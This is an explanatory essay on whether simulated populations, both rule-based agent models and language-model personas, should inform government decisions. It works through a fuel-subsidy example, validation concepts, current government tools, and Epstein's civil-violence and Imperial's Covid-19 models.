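# Should simulated populations inform consequential government decisions?

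## What a simulated population is

A simulated population is a set of artificial people in a computer whose combined behaviour represents that of a real public. Researchers build these populations, and governments can now commission them, to study how people might respond to a tax, a lockdown or a price change before anyone imposes it. There are two main ways to make the artificial people. In an agent-based model, they follow rules a programmer has written. In the newer approach, a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, answers questions while playing each person in turn.

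Suppose a finance ministry plans to end its fuel subsidy next month and asks its analysts how the public would react. Nigeria removed its subsidy in 2023, and *Fuel subsidy reform in Nigeria* (Adekaiyaoja, Nwagbo and Thibos) reports that the reform brought fiscal gains but that its costs reached households sooner than its benefits. President Bola Tinubu's main challengers in January's election now say they would restore the subsidy, according to *Fuel subsidy becomes Nigerian election battleground* (Onukwue, 2026). Fuel prices have also led to protests in other countries (Kent and Humayun, 2026, *Skyrocketing fuel prices spark protests around the globe*). The ministry would like an answer within days, and a simulation can supply one, but the value of that answer depends on how the analysts produce it.

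### Agents that follow written rules

The agents in an agent-based model are individuals who differ from one another, act on their own and interact. They can stand for people, households, vehicles or whole organisations, according to *Design of policy digital twins incorporating multi-level agent based modelling* (2026). Besides the agents, a model needs a space or network that connects them and a set of rules for what they do. *Agent-Based Modelling* (2020) adds the engine that drives it all, a program that executes the rules again and again and totals the results. For the fuel subsidy, the work might go like this:

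1. The analysts create 10,000 households and give each an income, a home district, a weekly fuel bill and a level of anger.
2. They place the households on a map or link them in a network, which settles who can see or hear whom.
3. They write the rules. One rule might raise a household's anger when fuel takes more than a tenth of its income. Another might send a household into the street once its anger passes a limit and three of its contacts are already there.
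4. They raise the pump price. The program applies every rule to every household, updates them all and starts again, with each round standing for one day.
5. The program counts the protesters in each round. Where the rules involve chance, the analysts repeat the whole run many times.

No rule in this list describes a riot, so if one occurs, it emerges from households responding to one another, much as a flock of starlings turns without a leader because each bird responds to its neighbours. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) makes this comparison. Joshua Epstein's model of civil violence, probably the best-known rule-based simulation of unrest, works the same way.

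A textbook case with ten agents shows why the results can surprise even the person who wrote the rules. The first agent protests unprompted, the second joins once one other agent is protesting, the third once two are, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. All ten end up protesting. If the second agent is changed so that it also waits for two others, only the first agent protests, even though the average agent has hardly changed.

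Because of this sensitivity, *Integrating models of human behaviour between the individual and population levels* considers agent-based models often better suited to exploring possible mechanisms than to predicting what real people will do. Modellers have also often assumed the rules without a clear link to data or social theory, as Larooij and Törnberg point out. Even a model that reproduces a known pattern offers only a possible explanation, because quite different rules might produce the same pattern.

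### A language model that answers as citizens

A language model needs no hand-written rules of behaviour. The analysts give it a persona, a short description of a person, and it answers as that person. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025), for example, used a prompt that begins "You are a US citizen with voting rights" and goes on to state the year and the person's sex, race and education. The answers make up a synthetic respondent, which takes the place of a survey participant. Researchers call a set of synthetic respondents a silicon sample, and Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, which compares such answers with those of real people, also speaks of synthetic surveys. The ministry's analysts would proceed roughly as follows:

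1. They take the make-up of the population from the census or a large survey: how many people there are of each age, region and level of schooling.
2. They write personas to match. One might be a 34-year-old minibus driver in a northern city with two children and secondary schooling.
3. They add the news that the subsidy will end next month and a question with fixed answers, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose".
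4. They record the model's answer and repeat the procedure with the next persona.
5. They add up the answers and weight them to the census.

The type of answer collected in step 4 varies. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which treats each call to the model as one random draw from the answers such a person might give. Some models also let the analyst read off the probability of every option. In *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026) instead ask the model to state how likely each persona is to do several things, such as go to work or use public transport, and then average the figures over all personas.

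Suppose 60% of the personas live in cities, but the census figure is 45%. If 50% of the urban personas and 70% of the rural ones oppose the reform, the raw total is 58% opposed. Weighting the answers by the census shares gives 0.45 × 50 + 0.55 × 70, or 61%. This corrects the mix of personas but not wrong answers within a group.

Correct totals also don't guarantee a realistic population, which is the central point of *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026). Suppose half the people in a country drive to work, and these same people are the half who oppose the reform. A silicon sample in which driving and opposition were unrelated could match both totals, but half of its opponents would not drive. A ministry that used this sample to design compensation for drivers would expect to reach only half of the opponents, when it would actually reach all of them.

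A persona usually describes a type of person, whereas a digital twin copies one real individual. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers give a model someone's earlier survey answers, interview transcripts and other personal information, then ask it to predict that person's responses. Koaik and colleagues apply the term "digital twin" to a whole artificial population, and engineers apply it to copies of machines. Limiting the term to copies of individual people is more useful for testing, since analysts can put the same question to the twin and to the person.

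### Language-model agents that talk to one another

The personas in a silicon sample don't interact, so the minibus driver's answer has no effect on anyone else's. This is a serious limitation if the ministry cares about protest, where people watch what others do. A hybrid design adds interaction by putting language models inside an agent-based model. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) limits the idea of a collective simulation to cases where individual human-like agents generate behaviour, interact in a shared environment and produce a collective outcome.

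Each agent has a persona and usually a memory. In every round the program assembles a prompt from the persona, the stored memories, the day's fuel price and any messages from the agent's contacts. The language model then writes what the agent does or says, and the program passes on any message and stores the event for later rounds. After thirty rounds the analysts count the agents on strike. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) treats each combination of memory, personality and reasoning components as a separate model that needs its own test.

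Analysts have to decide how much behaviour to leave to the language model and how much to write as rules, which *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) identifies as a central design question. For example, they could compute household budgets by rule and use the language model only for the argument about striking. Each part they leave to the model makes the results harder to explain. If a purely rule-based run ends in a riot, an analyst can trace the riot to the rules that caused it. With a language model, as Larooij and Törnberg note, it is virtually impossible to determine why a given input led to a given output, and the same input may produce a different output next time.

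### Four kinds of output

"How would the public react?" can mean several things, and the same software will produce a number for any of them.

| Output | The ministry's question | What would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of present opinion | What share of adults opposes ending the subsidy today? | A good survey of real people in the same week |
| Prediction of a reaction to a change | How far would petrol sales fall because the subsidy ended? | An experiment, or a comparison with places that kept the subsidy |
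| Forecast of an event | Will more than 10,000 people protest in the capital within 30 days? | Waiting and counting, over many such forecasts |
| Exploration of what could happen | By what routes could a price rise lead to a national strike? | No single observation; planners judge whether the routes are possible and worth preparing for |

The reaction to a policy change is a treatment effect, the difference between what happens with the policy and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe both in the same place at the same time, so checking a predicted effect requires a comparison group. A forecast can be checked without one if it clearly describes the event and gives a date.

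Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, distinguishes sharply between measuring opinion and forecasting events. A measurement concerns something that exists now, and public opinion is a fuzzy thing to measure. A forecast concerns a quantity that does not exist yet but can be counted later, such as ballots. Recht points out that one can forecast an election from economic growth and the president's approval rating without interviewing any voters, which may work well as a forecast but does not measure anyone's opinion.

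It is easy to mistake one kind of output for another in a briefing. If 61% of personas oppose the reform, that is at most an estimate of opinion, and most people who oppose a policy never march against it. If riots break out in 70 of 100 runs of an agent-based model, the 70% describes the model under its chosen rules. It can be treated as a probability for the country only after the model's earlier figures have proved accurate when checked against real events. A sound forecast would also start from the base rate, which is how often unrest follows such reforms. Exploration supports the weakest claim of the four, and *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues that simulations built on language models are mainly valuable for this purpose, because they can uncover patterns and suggest hypotheses.

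### The vocabulary of testing

Validation means testing a simulation's output against what real people said or did. If simulated drivers buy 8% less petrol after a price rise and real drivers buy 3% less, whether the gap matters depends on how the simulation will be used. Larooij and Törnberg adopt a definition that ties validation to the accuracy a model needs for its intended purpose, so a simulation validated for estimating opinion is not automatically validated for forecasting riots.

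Fitting means adjusting a model's settings until it reproduces known data. Koaik and colleagues fit a straight line for each behaviour, multiplying the agents' average probability by one number, adding another, and capping the result. Suppose the average probability of staying at home was 0.4 on a day when real traffic fell by 10%, and 0.8 on a day when it fell by 30%. Multiplying by 50 and subtracting 10 gives 10 and 30. But two adjustable numbers can match any two such days whose averages differ, however poor the agents' answers, so the perfect match is no evidence that the simulation works.

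An out-of-sample test uses outcomes that could not have influenced how the model was built or trained. On a third day the agents' average is 0.6, so the line predicts a 20% fall in traffic. If traffic actually fell by 12%, the analysts learn that the simulation was off by 8 percentage points that day. If they then adjust the line to fit the third day, that day can no longer serve as an out-of-sample test.

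Language models make this test harder to arrange, because their training text may already describe the outcome. A model asked to predict the response to Nigeria's 2023 reform may be drawing on news reports about it. Koaik and colleagues fitted their line to pandemic data up to March 2021 and tested it on data from October 2021 onward. This split keeps the test data out of the fitting, but it doesn't keep that data out of the language model, which was released years later. Hullman and colleagues call this problem leakage. One remedy they suggest is to study only settings that verifiably came after the model's training data.

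Systematic error runs in one direction and does not shrink when analysts simulate more people. If true opposition is 50% and the model gives every persona a 60% chance of opposing, a run with 100 personas will usually land within ten points of 60%, and a run with 10,000 within one point. The larger run looks more precise, but its result is still about ten points too high. Errors can also cancel in the national total while distorting comparisons between groups. Suppose true opposition is 50% in both town and country, but the simulation produces 45% in towns and 55% in the country. If the two populations are equal, the national figure is right, yet the ministry would see a ten-point divide that does not exist. Hullman and colleagues stress this case because small errors that vary with the characteristic under study can badly distort an estimated effect.

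Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of protest on 100 occasions, protests should follow on about 30 of them. A single protest or a single quiet month shows almost nothing about whether a forecaster is calibrated. Modellers also use the word for other things. Koaik and colleagues call their fitted line a calibration layer, and in Hullman and colleagues statistical calibration means correcting simulated answers with a sample of human ones. An official who hears that a simulation "is calibrated" should ask which of these the speaker means.

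### Why fluent answers are not evidence of accuracy

A language model asked to speak as the minibus driver might write a convincing paragraph about school fees, the price of diesel and why the drivers will strike. If asked again, it might write an equally convincing one about why they cannot afford to lose a day's income. A real driver could have said either. The ministry needs to know how many drivers would say each and how many would act on it, which single answers cannot show. Training on human writing makes a model likely to produce plausible text whether or not the proportions are right. Recht compares the appeal of silicon samples to the chatbot illusion that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum criticised half a century ago.

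The model's stated reasons are not a check either. Hullman and colleagues cite evidence that these reasons can leave out features of the prompt that systematically affected the answer. Asking people whether they can tell simulated answers from human ones, as some researchers do, tests whether the text resembles human text. A silicon sample could pass that test even if every percentage estimated from it were wrong.

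Plausibility checks have some use. Koaik and colleagues confirm that stricter lockdowns keep more of their simulated people at home, and a simulation that showed the opposite would need fixing. They acknowledge that this establishes plausibility, not a causal effect. Anyone at the ministry could have guessed that higher fuel prices make people angrier. The analysts were asked how much angrier, and which people, and a wrong answer to those questions can sound as plausible as a right one.

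## Deciding what the simulation may be used for

How much harm a plausible but wrong answer does depends on how the ministry uses it. If a simulated driver objects to a sentence in a draft announcement and no real driver would, an official loses a few minutes. If the ministry sends riot police to a district because its simulated residents went on strike, the mistake harms real people. The official who commissions a simulation therefore has to decide what it will be used for before anyone builds or buys it.

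Most requests are for one of six uses, listed here from those that require the least evidence to those that require the most: finding faults in a message, pretesting a questionnaire, comparing options, estimating support, forecasting unrest and replacing consultation.

### From checking a draft to replacing consultation

When a simulation is used to find faults in a message, it produces a list of possible objections, and a person can judge each one by reading it. The list can be useful even if most of the objections are wrong. An empty list doesn't show that the message has no faults, because the personas may have missed what real readers would notice.

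Pretesting a questionnaire is similar, since real people will still answer the final version. *More Parameters Than Populations* (2025), a review of language models in survey research, describes work by Adhikari and colleagues, who simulated cognitive interviews, in which a researcher asks test participants how they understood each question. The simulation helped adapt American survey questions for South Africa but also had pitfalls. A study of disaster preparedness, *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026), found that its best simulated answers came within roughly one step of real ones on a five-point scale, which can be the difference between "neutral" and "oppose". That accuracy is enough to help spot a question that everyone answers the same way, or to plan how many people to survey. The study concludes that synthetic respondents should be used in designing a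 survey but not in analyzing its results.

Comparing options requires a more reliable simulation, because the option it ranks last may be dropped before any real people are asked about it. Comparing can still be easier than estimating support. Suppose 50% of the public would oppose ending the subsidy if the compensation were cash payments, and 55% if it were cheaper bus fares. A simulation that adds ten points to both figures still ranks the options correctly. One that gives 62% for cash and 58% for bus fares reverses the order, even though its average error is smaller.

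D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, show why success at one job does not carry over to another. They gave four language models the profiles of real people who had answered a 2024 European Union survey about artificial intelligence and work, then compared the models' answers with those people's own. They checked three properties separately:

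- Predictive validity concerns whether the simulated answer matches the same person's real answer. The ministry would need it to work out which households require help.
- Distributional validity concerns whether the answers have the right average and spread. The ministry would need it to estimate how many people are strongly opposed.
- Substantive validity concerns whether relationships survive, such as which age groups are more favourable. The ministry would need it to learn whether drivers object more than other people do.

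Several of the simulated samples preserved much of the real order of age and education groups on broad attitudes, but a sample could do this and still get the levels wrong. Attitudes to concrete uses of AI at work were particularly hard to reproduce, which is discouraging for a ministry with a question about a concrete change. The researchers also trained conventional statistical models on the real answers for comparison. These predicted individuals best and came close to the true averages, but their predictions bunched too tightly around the middle, so a ministry worried about protest would miss the people at the extremes. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues decline to merge the three properties into one score because the weights would be arbitrary and the total could hide such trade-offs.

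To estimate support, a simulation must get the actual levels of support right, both for the country and for each group that matters. Smith found that synthetic surveys of Americans did this poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) points out that if simulated people are wrong in a systematic way, decisions based on them will repeat the error at scale. To forecast unrest, a simulation must predict both what people think and what they will do together on a particular day.

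Unlike the other jobs, replacing consultation would take more than better accuracy to justify. Shane Pereira and Elvin Xing of Singapore's Institute of Policy Studies, in IPS Commons' *AI use needs a cautionary pause*, imagine telling citizens that nobody asked for their views but that a model had predicted them. Many would reasonably wonder whether anyone had heard them. Consultation also brings up concerns that officials did not know to ask about. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026), a guide for political parties on simulated focus groups, rules out simulation for that kind of discovery, however low the stakes. It cites evidence that language-model agents drift out of their assigned roles, agree too readily and suppress minority views.

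### What governments use now

Singapore has built a tool for the least demanding of these jobs, testing draft announcements. *Before It Goes Public*, a September 2026 article by GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, describes the agency's app, Echo. An officer pastes in a draft, and the app generates possible reactions from personas representing different kinds of Singaporeans. The app also reviews pictures, which the agency justifies with the example of a British lockdown poster from January 2021. The poster showed women cleaning, teaching and minding children while the only man sat on a sofa, and the British government withdrew it within days.

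The Echo team built its personas from transcripts of real focus groups, so the personas' reactions trace back to opinions Singaporeans have expressed. Organising a new focus group and analysing the results can take months, which limits how many drafts an agency can test. The findings may also stay with the team that paid for them, but the personas let other officers use them.

GovTech Singapore gives one worked example, a sample budget announcement of a S$2 billion top-up to a scheme that shares the cost of raising low wages for three years. A small-business owner persona objected to the cost, the regulatory burden and the effect on staffing. A "critical intellectual" persona asked what would change structurally after the three years. Clearer wording might answer the business owner, but the critical intellectual's question is about the policy itself, and a communications officer may have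 to pass it on.

The example shows what the tool returns, but not how often real readers would raise the same points. The business owner's objections did match concerns from earlier focus groups, but that would be expected of personas built from focus-group transcripts. A stronger test would give the same draft to a new group of people and count how many of their objections Echo had also produced, and how many of Echo's objections nobody in the group shared. The agency itself describes the output as "hypotheses, not conclusions" and wants officers to run sharper focus groups, not to hold fewer conversations with the public.

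Electric Twin, a British company, has larger ambitions for government. Ben Warner, Boris Johnson's chief data adviser during the pandemic, founded it with Alex Cooper, who ran mass testing at the health department. According to Government Transformation's *Permission to go*, an interview with Warner, the company's models replicate a population's responses with 96% accuracy and work 100,000 times faster than a traditional survey. A company listing, Greenbook's *Electric Twin*, puts the accuracy at "up to 96%" and shows that this is one minus the average error, not the share of answers that are correct. If the error is in percentage points, the simulated figures differ from the real ones by about four points on average in the best case.

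Warner says the company badly wants government as a customer but struggles to win it. Suppliers have to get onto procurement frameworks and fill in so many documents that, he says, "there's almost a whole industry just to get in". He blames a loss of trust in civil servants' ability to spend their budgets well. His examples of government use are hypothetical. The energy department could explore policy ideas and their side effects, and the Treasury could try out measures that it cannot float in public because they would move markets. The customers named in *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study* (Lagonsin, 2026) are the newspaper publisher News UK and the mobile operator Lebara.

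UKTN's *Former head of the Civil Service joins British AI startup* reports that Simon Case, who led the Civil Service until 2024, has joined the company's ethics board. His appointment lends the company credibility, but it does not show that any department has relied on its product.

Electric Twin also funded a study that compared its simulated answers with those of 7,755 real people from seven online sampling services. Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study* reports that the simulated results could fall within the range of the human ones, and Lagonsin adds that they fell within it on most questions. But the human services differed by as much as 20 points on voting intention. If seven surveys put a party between 25% and 45%, a simulation can land inside that range and still be badly wrong. Both authors registered their plan in advance and hold shares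 in Electric Twin. Warner concludes that the method can be trusted for "exploratory and iterative" research, which fits shortlisting much better than a final decision.

There is little evidence that simulated populations are used elsewhere in government. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) reports that public institutions increasingly use simulated opinion, and gives examples such as simulating rural voters' reactions to climate laws, but it names no government that has done this. Other material comes from companies that sell simulations. The PSC, a consultancy, offers to build personas from a client's interview transcripts and advises clients to plan how they will test the results. Artificial Societies sells simulated lawmakers, regulators and civil servants to government-affairs teams, whose work is to influence governments.

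### The argument from missing evidence

The best argument for using simulations more widely is that the alternative is a guess by a few people who resemble one another. Warner recalls working on a plan for green industry in Downing Street, where many questions had no survey data behind them and the answer was always that there was no time to get any. Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, describes watching four men from the same school make policy there overnight, over pizza and beer, for announcement in the morning. Mulgan (2026), in *Knowledge Twins*, observes that everything a government does rests on some model of how the world works, even if nobody has written it down. A simulated nurse or bus driver might at least raise something that a small group of similar officials had not considered.

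This is a good argument for using simulations to raise questions, but a weaker one for using them to supply numbers, partly because evidence is often missing for reasons other than a lack of time. In April 2022, for instance, Britain's Ministry of Justice told prison staff to stop calling prisoners "residents", and government sources said softer language had damaged public confidence. Gilbert could find no polling on what the public thought prisoners should be called. Nothing in this account suggests an emergency, so the ministry could have commissioned a poll and read the 60 years of research on how labels affect offenders.

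Gilbert's costlier example is a £3.7 billion reform of probation that the same ministry launched in 2014 without a pilot. The ministry paid companies by results, although the data on reoffending took two years to arrive and could not be tied to any one company. It had real probation staff to ask, and it went ahead despite their objections.

Real data was sometimes available even during the pandemic. Warner says his team used emergency purchasing rules to get survey data on public behaviour during the first lockdown, but could no longer do so by the second and third. The obstacle was procurement, which he says also keeps Electric Twin out. A department that can sign a contract for simulated respondents before a crisis can also sign one for a standing panel of real people.

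A survey can take only days. StatSocial's *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study* (2026) gives days to weeks for an online panel that people choose to join, and weeks to months for a panel recruited by random selection. StatSocial sells digital twins, so it has an incentive to make surveys look slow. Online panels have faults too, as the 20-point gaps in voting intention show. But weighting for age, education and other characteristics removed more than 80% of the differences between the seven services, so much of the disagreement came from who was in each sample, which analysts can partly correct.

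That leaves decisions that ministers really must take overnight, and those they have to keep secret. Secrecy is the harder problem. If interviewers ask thousands of motorists about ending a fuel subsidy on the first of the month, some will fill their tanks and tell their neighbours. The ministry could still ask what people spend on fuel, how they get to work and whether they would trust a promise of compensation, without revealing a date. It would then know who stands to lose most, but not how they would react to the announcement.

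### When a poor estimate is worse than none

Whether a rough number from the simulation is better than nothing when there is no time for a survey depends on how often such numbers are right and what the ministry would do without one.

Suppose the ministry can end the subsidy at once or phase it out over a year. Phasing it out costs 30 million whatever happens. Ending it at once costs nothing extra if the public accepts the change and 100 million if there is serious resistance. Past reforms suggest the two outcomes are equally likely. The expected cost of ending it at once is 50 million, so without a simulation the ministry should phase it out.

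Now suppose the ministry has a simulation that predicts either resistance or acceptance and is right 60% of the time in both cases. When it predicts acceptance, the chance of resistance is still 40%, so ending the subsidy at once has an expected cost of 40 million. Phasing it out is still cheaper, so the ministry should do that whichever outcome the simulation predicts. If the ministry follows the simulation instead, it pays 30 million in half of cases and an average of 40 million in the other half. Its average cost is then 35 million, which is 5 million more than if it had never run the simulation.

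If the simulation is right 80% of the time, there is only a 20% chance of resistance when it predicts acceptance. Ending the subsidy at once then costs 20 million on average, and the overall expected cost falls to 25 million. With these costs, the simulation helps only if it is right more than 70% of the time. The ministry can find out whether its simulation is that good only from a record of earlier predictions and their outcomes.

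Errors matter less when a simulation is used to look for faults in a draft. If one objection in ten is sound and an official can dismiss the other nine in a few minutes, the exercise was probably worthwhile. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, suggests that the most useful role for a language model may be to help decide where to send scarce human researchers. In *AI Simulations of Audience Attitudes and Policy Preferences*, Wihbey and D'Alonzo review the research and reach a similar view. They find language models effective for preliminary tasks such as refining surveys but generally unreliable as substitutes for people, especially in policy settings.

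### The evidence each job needs

Novelli and colleagues turn this kind of advice into a grid that sorts simulations by their purpose, the damage a wrong result could do, and how closely the simulated people are based on real data. A party may use personas that aren't based on real data to generate ideas internally. If the results will shape choices that are limited in reach and fairly easy to reverse, the simulation needs better data and preferably some human checking. When errors could spread widely and do a lot of damage, human checking is required, and even then the party may use the results to suggest what to test next but not what to deploy.

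Governments have more reason for caution than parties do. A party with a bad slogan loses votes, whereas a government can raise prices for everyone or send in the police. For a government, the same considerations lead to requirements like these:

| Job | Can officials undo a mistake? | Who bears it? | What real data could they get? | Evidence needed before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faults in a message | Yes, while the draft is private | The drafting team | Past focus groups and complaints | An official's judgement of each objection; an empty list counts for nothing |
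| Pretesting a questionnaire | Yes, until the survey starts | The survey team, then anyone who relies on the results | A small pilot | A pilot of the final version with real people |
| Comparing options | Yes, until officials discard or announce an option | Everyone the chosen option affects | Earlier surveys and trials of similar options | Correct rankings of similar options in the past, and a test of the finalists with real people |
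| Estimating support | Partly; a published figure is hard to withdraw | The whole public, above all groups whose views it gets wrong | A new survey, often within days or weeks | Close agreement with real surveys on the same subject, for each group that matters, and a fresh human sample if the decision is costly to reverse |
| Forecasting unrest | Often not, once police act or a reform stops | Protesters, bystanders and those who needed the reform | Records of past protests and price rises | A record of dated forecasts that did better than the base rate |
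| Replacing consultation | No, once the decision is final | Everyone who should have had a say | The people themselves | No accuracy figure is enough; officials have to consult |

A simulation's use can also move down this table after a department has bought it. Pereira and Xing expect organisations that own such tools to hold fewer interviews and focus groups, and Novelli and colleagues add that staff who stop doing that work lose the skill. They also warn of "results shopping", in which someone commissions simulations until one gives the answer they want. Simulated results can also be passed on without being labelled as simulated. In March 2026 Axios cited findings on trust in doctors and nurses from a startup called Aaru, and it later emerged that they came from a simulation rather than a survey. A department can make such misuse less likely by writing down the job and the question before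 the first run and keeping the results of every run.

The finance ministry's question about how the public would react to the end of the fuel subsidy involves all six jobs. The decision affects almost every household. A later government could restore the subsidy, but people would already have paid the higher prices. The ministry has about a month. On the first day, its analysts can test the draft announcement on a set of personas, use other personas to find confusing survey questions, and order an online survey of real people. If there are eight possible compensation schemes, the personas can help narrow them to three or four for the survey. A scheme that the drivers' union prefers should stay in the survey even if the personas rank it last.

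The share of people who oppose the reform should come from the survey. To estimate the risk of protest, the analysts should start with what happened after earlier price rises, and leave out the simulation's percentage unless the simulation has a record of successful forecasts. Officials also need to talk to the drivers' union and to groups that represent poor households, regardless of how simulated minibus drivers responded. If the minister insists on deciding tomorrow, the analysts can hand over the list of objections and the history of earlier price rises, but they should state in the briefing that nobody has measured the level of public support.

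## Testing rule-based simulations of crowds and epidemics

Besides studying earlier price rises, the finance ministry's analysts could build a rule-based simulation of protest. They might well start from Joshua Epstein's model of civil violence, because its central rule is short enough to check by hand. Imperial College London's simulation of Covid-19 is much larger, and its results were part of the advice British ministers had when they imposed a lockdown in March 2020. Both models depend on assumptions about how people behave, and many of the same tests apply to them.

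### Epstein's rule

Epstein's *Modeling civil violence* (2002) describes a grid of 1,600 squares on which about 1,100 agents and far fewer police officers move at random. Each agent is either quiet or active (openly rebelling). On its turn, it weighs its grievance against the risk of arrest.

Grievance (G) is hardship (H) multiplied by one minus legitimacy (L):

G = H × (1 − L)

Hardship runs from 0 to 1 and differs between agents. Legitimacy, the extent to which people accept the government's right to rule, is the same for every agent. If legitimacy is 1, even severe hardship causes no grievance against the government. Epstein's example is Londoners during the Blitz.

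The agent estimates its probability of arrest (P) from what it can see nearby, where C is the number of officers and A the number of active agents, counting itself:

P = 1 − e^(−2.3 × C/A)

Epstein chose the constant 2.3 so that a lone agent facing one officer would estimate its chance of arrest at about 0.9. The agent's net risk is P multiplied by its risk aversion (R), which also runs from 0 to 1. The agent rebels if its grievance exceeds its net risk by more than a threshold, which Epstein set at 0.1.

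Take an agent with a hardship of 0.8 and a risk aversion of 0.5:

| Legitimacy | What the agent sees | Grievance | Chance of arrest | Net risk | Grievance minus net risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | One officer, no other rebels | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.45 | −0.29 | Stays quiet |
| 0.3 | One officer, no other rebels | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.11 | Rebels |
| 0.8 | One officer, 19 other rebels | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.11 | Rebels |

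In the second row, the government has lost most of its legitimacy. In the third, the government is as legitimate as in the first, but one officer can't arrest twenty people, so the agent joins. Every agent that joins lowers the risk for others nearby, so a few angry agents who happen to meet can set off a large outburst.

### Why the model is not a forecast

Epstein's grid stays calm for long periods and then has sudden outbursts, which he counted whenever more than 50 agents were active. The gaps between outbursts averaged 60 rounds, with a standard deviation of 55, so the average is little help in predicting when the next one will come, even for someone who knows all the rules.

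Epstein did find a possible warning sign. A measure of tension, which combines high grievance, a large share of quiet agents and low risk aversion, rose before each outburst. But he could see every agent's private grievance in the model, which a government can't do with its citizens.

Another result seems relevant to the ministry's question about whether to end the fuel subsidy at once or phase it out. When Epstein lowered legitimacy from 0.9 to 0.2 in small steps, no large outburst followed. When he cut it from 0.9 to 0.7 in one jump, one did. In the model, the gradual reduction avoids an outburst because police arrest the angriest agents one at a time before others can join them, so the prison population grows steadily. Phasing out the subsidy may be safer, but this result applies to the reform only if the ministry plans to jail protesters as they appear.

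The inputs are also hard to measure. Epstein writes that he makes "no pretense to measuring" hardship or legitimacy, yet small errors in either can change the outcome. In the second row of the table, an agent with a hardship of 0.78 instead of 0.8 would stay quiet, because its grievance minus its net risk would fall just under the threshold of 0.1. No survey can measure hardship that precisely. *Practicality of Agent-Based Modeling of Civil Violence* (2015) calls inputs like these proxies for complicated social processes, and concludes that the model describes outbursts better than it explains them.

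Quite different rules can also produce sudden outbursts. In the textbook case of ten protesters, each agent looks only at how many others have joined, and police play no part. *Understanding the Dynamics of Violent Political Revolutions in an Agent-Based Framework* describes a third model, by Braha, that reproduces the distribution of real episodes of unrest by simulating how unrest spreads through social and communication networks. The model in *A dynamic model of nonviolent resistance strategy* multiplies grievance by peer pressure and compares the result with the disadvantages of joining. These differences matter for policy because adding police usually reduces rebellion in Epstein's model but has no effect in the textbook case. If both models fit the record of past riots, the ministry can't use that record to choose between them.

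Researchers have compared models of this kind with real data. *Affinity and Hostility in Divided Communities* (2015) reviews several of them, including one that reproduced the statistical pattern of service protests in South Africa's Gauteng province from 2004 to 2010, and a national model, based on Epstein's, that was meant to inform military decision-makers about how a population might respond to their actions. According to *An agent-based model of urban insurgence*, Fonoberova and colleagues checked an Epstein-type model against crime data from 5,660 American cities. These comparisons are useful, but a model can match the number and size of protests over seven years and still be wrong about the town and week of every one. Forecasts of particular protests need a stricter test that counts hits and false alarms.

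### What Imperial College assumed and projected

Imperial's simulation, CovidSim, used far more data than Epstein's. In *Report 9*, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) spread simulated individuals across Great Britain according to population density. They used census figures to form households, and data on class sizes, workplaces and commuting to decide whom each individual would meet. Infected individuals could pass on the virus at home, at school, at work or in the wider community.

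The researchers had much less evidence on what people would do when the government told them to stay at home, so they made assumptions:

| Measure | Share who comply | Change in contacts among those who comply |
|---|---|---|
| People with symptoms stay at home for 7 days | 70% | 75% fewer outside the household |
| The whole household stays at home for 14 days | 50% | 75% fewer in the community, twice as many at home |
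| People over 70 keep their distance | 75% | 50% fewer at work, 75% fewer elsewhere, 25% more at home |
| Everyone keeps their distance | No separate figure; all households take part | 25% fewer at work, 75% fewer in the community, 25% more at home |

Neil Ferguson, who led the work, explained where such figures came from in a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). In a February 2020 paper, his team warned that reliable estimates existed only for school closures and added, "Plausible values have been selected". For a paper in early March, the team assumed that closing pubs, restaurants, stadiums and similar places would cut transmission in the wider community by 16%. Ferguson had quickly searched for studies of how people spend their time, estimated that these places accounted for 5.3% of the relevant hours, and tripled that figure because crowding seemed likely to make them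 riskier. He no longer has a record of which studies he used. A later analysis by Public Health England gave the 16% some support.

*Report 9*, dated 16 March, projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if the government did nothing and nobody changed their behaviour, a scenario the researchers called unlikely. The best package of measures for slowing the epidemic would still result in about 250,000 deaths and push demand for intensive care to at least eight times capacity. Under measures strict enough to make the epidemic shrink, projected deaths over two years ranged from 5,600 to 120,000, depending on which measures the government chose, how early it triggered them and how contagious the virus was.

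### How the results reached ministers

CovidSim results first went to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), the main channel for scientific advice to the British government, on 20 February. On 3 March SAGE compared Imperial's results with those of a separate model from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, and the two largely agreed. Projections of this kind soon appeared on whiteboards in Downing Street. BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* describes photographs of the whiteboards, one with a graph suggesting that an unrestricted epidemic would leave more than 100,000 people dying in hospital corridors. *Report 9* concluded that suppression, meaning measures strict enough to make the epidemic shrink, was the only viable strategy, and the lockdown began a week later.

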